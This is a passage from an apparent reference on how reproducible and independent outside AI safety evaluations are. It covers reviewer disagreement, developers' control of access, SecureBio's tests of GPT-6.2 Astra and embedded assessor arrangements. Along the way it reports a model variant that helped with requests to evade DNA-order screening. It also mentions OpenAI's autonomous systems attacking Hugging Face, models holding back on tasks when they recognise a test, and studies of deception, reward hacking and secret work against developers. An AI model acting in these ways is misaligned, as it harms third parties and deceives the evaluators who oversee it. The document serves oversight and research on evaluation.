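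The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with over five times as many papers and did not tell the reviewers about it (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

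| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Cortes and Lawrence give the 2014 disagreement rate as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%, the figure that Beygelzimer and colleagues use. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. Their actual disagreement rate was only about a third lower than that. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

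Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of replies, the reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer conceded that the other committee was right. Some committees disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each had a flaw it considered fatal.

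Reviewers could also flag a paper for an ethics review, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but whether a concern came up depended mostly on who read the paper. If safety reviewers are similar, a report that passes one review without objections may still contain problems that a second team would raise.

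The comparison with AI safety is loose because conference reviewers judge whether work is new and interesting as well as sound. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Personal taste may matter less when a reviewer only has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. The 2021 figures may also exaggerate the disagreement, since some authors defended only the copy of their paper that had the better scores.

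Agreement between reviewers would not prove that they were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. When they followed up the 2014 papers seven years later, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations for the accepted papers. The scores did correlate with citations for the rejected papers, so reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work, and recognising weak work is the more useful skill for safety claims.

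### Planted mistakes

Nobody has a full list of the errors in a real paper, so medical researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors themselves. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, sent 420 reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and no group averaged more than 2.1 weaknesses.

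*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two short training packages or to no training, then sent them three papers in turn, each with nine major errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They were best at noticing a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

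Just after training, the two groups of trained reviewers found about three major errors, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group. Six months later, the advantage had disappeared. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, similarly concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely authors report their work.

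Reviewers have done no better with real manuscripts than with planted errors, though planted errors might be harder or easier to find than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Errors also remain in published papers. *The present and future of peer review* cites a check of psychology journals that found 18% of statistical results were incorrectly reported.

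Because some errors are harder to find than others, adding reviewers helps less than their average detection rate would suggest. If three independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding any given error, together they should find 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the errors. But suppose half the errors are easy, with a 55% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would find only about 53% of all errors and 14% of the hard ones. A fourth reviewer would add more if they had different skills or better access than the first three.

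The medical reviewers had only a manuscript, so their results are most relevant to reviews in which outsiders read a finished safety report. METR had weeks or months, confidential material and answers from the developer, so it probably finds a larger share of the errors, though nobody has measured that share. An organiser could measure it by planting faults in a mock safety report and its supporting transcripts, such as a token limit that cuts answers short or a threshold that changes between two chapters, and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. Such a body could use planted errors to score auditors objectively.

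### Checking the code

Rerunning a team's code catches some errors that reading misses. In the finance project described below, Cascad, a French non-profit, reran the code of 164 research teams and scored how closely it reproduced each team's reported results. The average score was 64.5 out of 100, but most teams' code reproduced the results either almost perfectly or barely at all.

Rerunning the published code can reveal that a published number did not come from it, but the rerun repeats any faults in the method. Teams with more reproducible code produced estimates that were closer together, and an increase of one standard deviation in Cascad's reproducibility score was associated with a 25% smaller spread. This does not show that checking code brings results together, because careful teams may both write tidier code and make fewer mistakes.

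AI conferences have mostly relied on disclosure rather than reruns. In 2019 NeurIPS encouraged authors to submit code, gave them a reproducibility checklist, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. The programme covered the whole conference, so there was no comparison group for testing whether results became more reliable. In 2021 NeurIPS asked authors to include a checklist on responsible research, with questions about code and data, in the submission itself. Beygelzimer and colleagues filled it in for their own report on the 2021 experiment. They had to answer "No" to the question about releasing everything needed to reproduce their results, because the review records were confidential. Readers could see from the checklist what was missing and why, but nobody outside the conference could rerun the analysis.

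### 164 teams analyse the same trades

The best evidence on whether review brings teams' results closer together comes from finance. In *Non-Standard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023) gave 164 teams the same 720 million trading records, covering 17 years of trading in a stock-index future. They asked each team to estimate the average yearly change in six features of the market. Some features were abstract, such as how efficiently the market sets prices, so each team had to choose its own measure. Others required little more than counting, such as the share of trading done for clients.

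Menkveld and colleagues call between-team variation the "non-standard error", to contrast it with the standard error that each team reports. They measured it with the interquartile range, which is less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. For market efficiency, the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points around a median of −1.1%, but one team reported a yearly change of +74,491%, which pushed the standard deviation to 5,817.5%.

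A typical team's standard error for market efficiency was 2.5 points. If the teams had differed only by sampling error of that size, the middle half of their estimates would have spanned about 3.4 points, roughly half the actual spread. Even for the clients' share of trading, where there was little to interpret, the middle half spanned 1.2 points around a median of −3.3%. Menkveld and colleagues paid the teams for accurate guesses about the spread, but the average guess was 72% too low.

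The teams then went through three rounds of feedback. Thirty-four experienced researchers reviewed the papers, with two assigned to each.

| Stage | What each team received | What it submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data and instructions | Estimates, a short paper and code |
| 2 | Comments from two anonymous reviewers | Revised estimates, paper and code |
| 3 | The five papers that reviewers had rated highest, without names | Revised estimates, paper and code |
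| 4 | Nothing new | Final estimates, with no need for code to support them |

Averaged over the six questions, the interquartile range fell 47.2%, from 7.2 points in the first stage to about 3.8 in the last. The range covering the middle 80% of estimates fell 68.2%, from 56.3 points to about 18. Both overall reductions were statistically significant. Menkveld and colleagues could not reliably determine how much each stage contributed, although more than half of the fall in the wider range seems to have come when teams first read their reviewers' comments.

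In the economics experiment, by comparison, prescribing a research design did not narrow the middle half of the estimates. One possible explanation is that a reviewer can respond to what a team did, including a step it misunderstood, whereas someone writing instructions can only try to anticipate misunderstandings. The two projects used different data and questions, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

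The finance project had no control group, because every team received feedback. Nobody knows how much the spread would have fallen if the teams had only had more time to check their own work, though such checking probably explains some of the 47% drop. The teams also had little reason to defend a bad estimate, because Menkveld and colleagues had promised co-authorship to everyone who completed the project, whatever they found. An AI developer with a release date has more to lose by changing a result.

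A controlled trial of review in AI evaluation would be feasible if review worked as well there. By the earlier sample-size formula, under the same assumptions, detecting a 47% cut in the standard deviation would take about 21 teams per group. One group would get reviewers' comments, and the other would get the same number of extra weeks without comments.

### Accuracy or conformity

Closer results are better only if the teams moved towards the truth. Menkveld and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the estimates with, and they thought none existed because several ways of analysing the data were reasonable. The later stages also encouraged imitation. In stage 3 every team saw the same five papers, and in stage 4 a team could adopt another's estimate without being able to produce it itself. If those five papers had shared a mistake, the other teams could have converged on it.

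Some of the movement was almost certainly an improvement. Menkveld and colleagues reran the analysis with many combinations of the teams' choices to see which mattered most. One risky choice was to calculate percentage changes at short intervals and scale them up to a year, which can magnify noise enormously. In one comparison, this method gave a median yearly change of −23,000% with daily data and −4.56% with yearly data. Reviewers can recognise that the first figure is absurd without knowing the true answer. The larger drop in the wider range, which is more sensitive to extreme estimates, fits the idea that feedback was good at removing such errors.

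Other differences came from choices with no right answer. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes almost always found that the market had become less efficient, while those that compared days and months were evenly divided, because they were measuring different things. Teams also had to choose what sign to give the change when a negative number becomes more negative. About a fifth called it positive, because the number had grown in size, and the rest called it negative. If reviewers persuaded every team to use one convention, the spread would shrink, but nobody would know more about the market. It would be useful for readers to be able to compare the results, but a clear label on each estimate would also make that possible.

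Papers that reviewers rated one standard deviation higher had estimates with a 33% smaller spread. It is unclear whether the reviewers recognised good work or preferred familiar methods that gave familiar answers.

AI evaluators can tell these explanations apart in ways that finance researchers could not. When three institutes debugged their maths scores for Llama 3.1 together, they could read the transcripts and confirm that the parser had rejected correct answers, so the scores converged by becoming more accurate. An organiser could also repeat the staged design with the imitation model suggested earlier, a program that answers exactly 90% of questions correctly. If scores moved from 84% to 90% after review, that would show that feedback had corrected errors, whereas scores gathering around 86% would show conformity.

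In tests of dangerous abilities, it also matters whether teams revise their scores up or down. Teams with low scores learn something about the model if they read about a better prompt, try it and confirm the higher score on reserved tasks. But if the team with the highest score lowers it to match the others without finding a fault in its test, the scores agree more closely while the group is less well informed about the model. Reviewers should therefore ask for a specific reason whenever a team lowers its score.

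### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

A correct finding makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. Casper, Singh and colleagues counted developers' public responses to evaluation findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

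They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning empirical findings about a named model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They examined 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

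That definition has to be strict because outsiders cannot otherwise connect a change to its cause. But a company that fixed a problem immediately, but privately or without crediting the evaluator, would still count as not having responded. The 86% is therefore the share of findings without a visible response, and the share that companies ignored could be much smaller. If developers had privately dealt with half of those 154 findings, the share without any response would be 43%. The Belfer Center researchers accordingly conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify.

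A missing response can also be reasonable. The finding may be wrong, or it may concern a model that the company has already withdrawn. A documented response does not prove that the fix worked, which takes a second test. In principle, a company could document a response to every finding while its models remained as easy to misuse as before.

Governments were not much more responsive in public. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes.

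Outside review is becoming more common. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators still have no uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). More audits will produce more findings, but the count suggests that publishing a finding does not reliably lead to a public answer.

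Developers also make evaluations harder to reproduce when they fix a problem without disclosing it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a jailbreak works on 60% of requests, and the developer then blocks it without saying so. A second team tries the same jailbreak a month later and gets 5%. Readers cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the safeguards changed, and the first team's reputation may suffer for a correct finding. If the developer published a dated note identifying the finding it had acted on and the model version with the fix, the second team could explain the gap. The developer could leave out how the fix works.

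## How developers' control of access shapes what evaluators find

A developer can influence an outside evaluation well before it produces any findings. The developer usually decides which team to invite, which version of the model to share, how long testing can last and what the team may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

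Restrictive access terms can add random error, so that equally good teams report different results. They can also bias every team's results in the same direction, or keep results out of public view. Only random error shows up as disagreement between teams. If every evaluator gets too little time to find a dangerous ability, they may all miss it and report similar results.

| What the developer decides | Most likely effect on published results |
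|---|---|
| Who tests | Pushes results one way if the developer knows which teams are lenient |
| Which checkpoint they test | Adds error in either direction, because the released model may be safer or more dangerous |
| Which safeguards stay on | Lowers danger scores if evaluators get only the fully protected version |
| How much of the model they can inspect | Lowers danger scores, because evaluators miss causes they can't see |
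| Time and computing budget | Adds random error and lowers danger scores |
| Confidentiality rules | Hide evidence and methods |
| Redaction | Hides evidence, and tilts the report if the developer removes mainly bad news |
| Right to withdraw | Hides whole assessments |
| Approval of publication | Hides findings and encourages milder wording |

These effects rest mainly on reasoning and a few cases, because no known study has randomly varied the terms that evaluators get.

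The choice of evaluator can bias a result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five teams' scores for the same dangerous ability would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer can predict which team will report the lowest score. If it always hires that team, the published score will average almost 6 points below the mean of all five. A developer could create a similar bias unintentionally by rehiring evaluators who were easy to work with. Hiring a second team wouldn't reveal the bias if that team also tended to report low scores.

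### The version that evaluators receive

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, has published an unusually clear example of how much the tested version matters. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block them. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders.

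| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even with the classifiers off, so the 2.1% result was a surprise. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user the method. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November and released the model on 17 November.

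The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so the test does not show that the public model would ever have helped. The weakness would have mattered if the classifiers had failed. Suppose they miss 5% of dangerous requests. If the model refuses only 2.1% of those, about 4.9% of all dangerous requests get through, compared with none if it refuses them all. This assumes that a request that gets past the classifiers is no more likely than any other to get the model to comply, but an attacker would try to write one that does both.

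A team that tested only the fully protected versions would have reported 100% refusal and missed the problem. If one team had tested the first version and reported 2%, and another had tested the updated version and reported 100%, both would have been correct. Readers can interpret both figures because SecureBio described each variant and gave the dates.

Evaluators who test a model before release often work on an unfinished version. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. *Scheming research*, a list of assessments by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, describes the GPT-5.3-Codex checkpoint that Apollo tested as near-final and representative of the released model. An evaluator can check this kind of description by repeating a few tests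 on the public version. A large change in the results would show that the earlier result no longer applied.

Differences in settings can also make a comparison unfair. OpenAI first published a score of 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a biology test that SecureBio had run. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI later corrected the score to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. The difference is small, but readers could not have known from the score alone that Astra had used web search.

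### How much evaluators can see

Researchers have proposed three levels of access so that evaluators, companies and regulators can describe it in the same terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Black-box": send requests and read the answers | Minimal |
| 2 | "Grey-box": some internal data too, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial |
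| 3 | "White-box": the model's parameters and internal activity | Comprehensive |

Deeper access helps an evaluator explain a result. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may be holding back because it has recognised a test. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the failure and whatever the model wrote, so they may mistake holding back for inability and underestimate how dangerous the model is. Access to internal data gives them a better chance of telling which explanation is right.

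A published access level would help explain why two teams got different results, but it would leave out some important terms of that access. SecureBio's most revealing variant differed from the public model in its safeguards, and testing it did not require seeing the model's internals. A team could also have white-box access for only two days, which the level would not show.

The right level of access depends on what the developer wants from the test. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's own result, testing a claim with an independent method, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Assessors need the developer's own test materials to confirm its result, and the freedom to choose other methods to test a claim independently.

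### Four days instead of twenty

According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For an earlier Astra model, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed it had received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

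On a benchmark, less time may only mean fewer repetitions. A team that can run a fifth as many has a little more than twice the random error from chance variation in the model's answers. Short deadlines do more damage when testers are searching for something rare. Suppose a skilled team finds a working jailbreak once every ten days on average, and is equally likely to find one on any day. The chance of finding at least one in t days is

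1 − e^(−t/10).

| Days of testing | Chance that one team finds a jailbreak | Chance that two independent teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 33% | 44% |
| 20 | 86% | 23% |

Two teams with one day each would usually agree, because both would usually find nothing. With four days each, they would disagree more often, but at least one of them would be much more likely to find the problem. A developer who judged outside testing only by whether the teams agreed could therefore conclude that one day was better than four. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice the chance of success probably changes as testers learn about a model.

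SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. It had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, though it had the updated configurations for only the last six. That is still short of 20 weekdays, but it gave SecureBio time to report the weak refusals and test the fix.

Investigators of an incident can also run short of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident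 or missing key details. With more days, people could have checked more of that work.

A small computing budget has a similar effect to a short deadline. In the hypothetical hacking test at the start of this reference, a developer could have kept the score below the danger threshold simply by paying for only one attempt per exercise.

### Withdrawal, redaction and approval

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms METR accepted when it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public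 report on all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR considers this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies still had other ways to limit what readers learned. A company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved non-public information for the report. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

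METR, which depends on good relations with the companies, also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A careful writer might cut such claims anyway, but if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak, its report would favour the companies, and readers have no way to check. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, although these could have helped readers see which company's safeguards were weakest. A developer without a veto can therefore still influence a report, because the evaluator will want access again.

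The right to leave without notice could distort the public record more than any redaction. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments, 20 of them are adverse, and companies withdraw from half of the adverse ones before publication. Ten adverse reports remain among 90 published ones, so readers see a rate of 11% instead of 20%. In general, if a share a of assessments is adverse and companies withdraw from a share w of those, the published rate is

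a(1 − w)/(1 − aw).

If some reports are withheld, the published reports could give a wrong overall picture even if each one is accurate and reproducible. Pre-registering the test plan would not solve this if the plan stayed private, because readers would not know that a report was missing.

Evaluators could expose the gap by registering each engagement before testing starts, in a public entry that names both parties, the general subject and the date the report is due. In the example, readers would see 100 entries and 90 reports, so they would know that the true adverse rate was between 10% (if none of the missing assessments was adverse) and 20% (if all were). They would not know why a company had withdrawn, and some companies would withdraw for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product. For a secret, unreleased model, the entry could be just a number and a due date, as with sealed test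 plans.

Registration might also discourage companies from taking part. METR let companies withdraw quietly to keep strong working relationships, and a company without that option may prefer not to join. A refusal would also reduce what the public learns, but it would be easier to see than a quiet withdrawal. Readers of METR's report know that four companies completed the pilot, but not whether any others started it.

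When evaluators, rather than developers, decline an assessment, they can leave a public record of it. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models it examined and states that it declined to give a formal assessment. This entry is not evidence of a good or bad result, but it keeps readers from assuming that Apollo never examined the model.

### The terms evaluators want

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations. Several of them, including METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce, have begun to use it. SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it applies the main terms:

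- It asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safety filters or safety training, and it reports which versions it received.
- It accepts no payment that depends on the results, and it discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public report.
- Developers see the report early and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
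- If it redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure. SecureBio had less than the standard's 20 days with the earlier Astra model, but readers can see the shortfall because SecureBio published its access terms beside the standard's. If another team with more time finds something SecureBio missed, readers can also take the shorter test into account.

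In September 2026, several AI companies proposed embedded evaluators, outside teams that work inside a company with access like that of its staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, sets out what would make such evaluations credible. Its more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. They also asked that evaluators be free to speak to staff one-on-one and to report directly to the company's board.

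The signatories also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when they reach unflattering conclusions. They accept redactions, but only for a limited time and to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. That would produce some of the data that studies of reproducibility lack. If three teams examined the same model with the same access, different access terms could not explain differences in their results. To keep the results independent, each team would have to write down its conclusions before discussing them with the others.

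### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR called it the first embedded partnership in the field and reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, a potential conflict that the press releases about the partnership did not mention. The open letter, published within days of the announcement, says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

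An evaluator with a commercial interest might still report honestly. Readers could better judge whether it had if Anthropic gave the same access to a team without such an interest and let both publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to challenge its assumptions and judge whether the evidence supports its safety cases. Assessors would also test safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and investigate serious incidents. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli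 a terze parti*, the principles call for competent, independent assessors and transparent methods, but limit access where law, security or intellectual property requires it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's description of the work with details from the assessors and press coverage.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
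|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
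| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Much of this access goes beyond what evaluators get in ordinary pre-release testing. METR can draw samples from different stages of the training run and choose its own searches and experiments within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task). Such a review could find faults in the tests that rerunning them would repeat.

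Assessors at OpenAI still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

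A company-approved list of interviewees can bias the evidence even if everyone on it tells the truth. Suppose 10 of 200 employees know of a serious problem, and an assessor interviews 20. If the assessor picks the 20 at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the ten is about 66%. If the company picks 20 people who work on successful safety projects, the chance could be close to zero. The assessor could reduce this risk by choosing some of the names at random from the staff directory.

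The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing. METR's pilot did not guarantee this.

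Critics see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its claim that OpenAI has this control.

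### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest without a contract like Accenture's. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses some of their products for free and works with their unreleased models, and that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR also reported that METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

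Banning all such ties would leave few qualified people to do the work. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosure at least lets readers see which way an evaluator might be biased. A result is also more convincing when two evaluators with different ties both reach it.

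Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum would help set up the fund. An evaluator would then be less likely to lose funding after an unwelcome report. But the Forum represents the developers, who might together prefer lenient evaluators, so someone outside the industry should probably decide who gets the money. The fund would not help evaluators who mainly worry about losing access to the models.

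### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. A model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, so a company should be careful about who can use it. Detailed reports can reveal training methods to competitors or a working attack to criminals. OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before the public hears about them.

Evaluators can address the security problem by working at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, and taking away only results that both sides have checked. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include such an on-site environment. SecureBio has tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, so such access is possible, at least for specialists a company trusts.

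SecureBio withholds material as dangerous if it appears on a list of hazardous topics or if experts from universities, civil society and governments consider it too risky, so the developer does not decide alone. Trade secrets are harder to judge, because only the developer may know which details would help a competitor. An evaluator can accept the developer's redaction and still tell readers how it affects the conclusion.

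SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports giving developers time to fix faults before evaluators publish their findings. OpenAI had a week between the preliminary findings and the updated configurations, and announcing the findings earlier would have done little for safety. Delay becomes a problem when it has no end date, or when the final report contains only the result after the fix. SecureBio published both the original and the later result about two weeks after the release.

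Evaluators also withhold information from developers, because a developer could train its model on their test questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some questions entirely private and compares the model's scores on them with its scores on the rest. It does not give developers the answers, reports only summary scores, and forbids training on its tests. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to make leaked copies easier to find.

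A secure enclave could keep the evaluator's questions and the developer's model private during an automated test. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. The evaluator would load encrypted questions, the developer would load an encrypted model, and only the agreed scores would come out. The enclave can also produce a signed record of the code it ran and a hash of the model file, so a second team could confirm that it had run the same code on the same checkpoint.

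Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended searches. Someone looking for a new jailbreak has to read the model's answers and decide what to try next, which reveals much of what the enclave was supposed to hide. Such searches work better on site, under a confidentiality agreement that lets evaluators publish the main findings. Neither method helps when a developer doesn't want the test to happen.

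### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to hire outsiders to do it. Companies may sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories do commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves much of that term undefined, and the three proposed access levels are an attempt to make it more precise.

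The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model in order to test it, and seek a fine if the developer refuses. Private evaluators lack this power, so a developer can turn down an outside team that asks to run a second test.

The United States has no federal law requiring outside evaluation, and the pledge that six companies' executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under this pledge, the White House Accord.

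Government testing before release has also depended on agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary cooperation with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. In August 2026, the Trump administration was working on a formal pre-release review but had not settled how long it would last or what access reviewers would get, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI*.

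American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to admit outside auditors each year, but an auditor could confirm that a company complies with the law without running a new test on a model.

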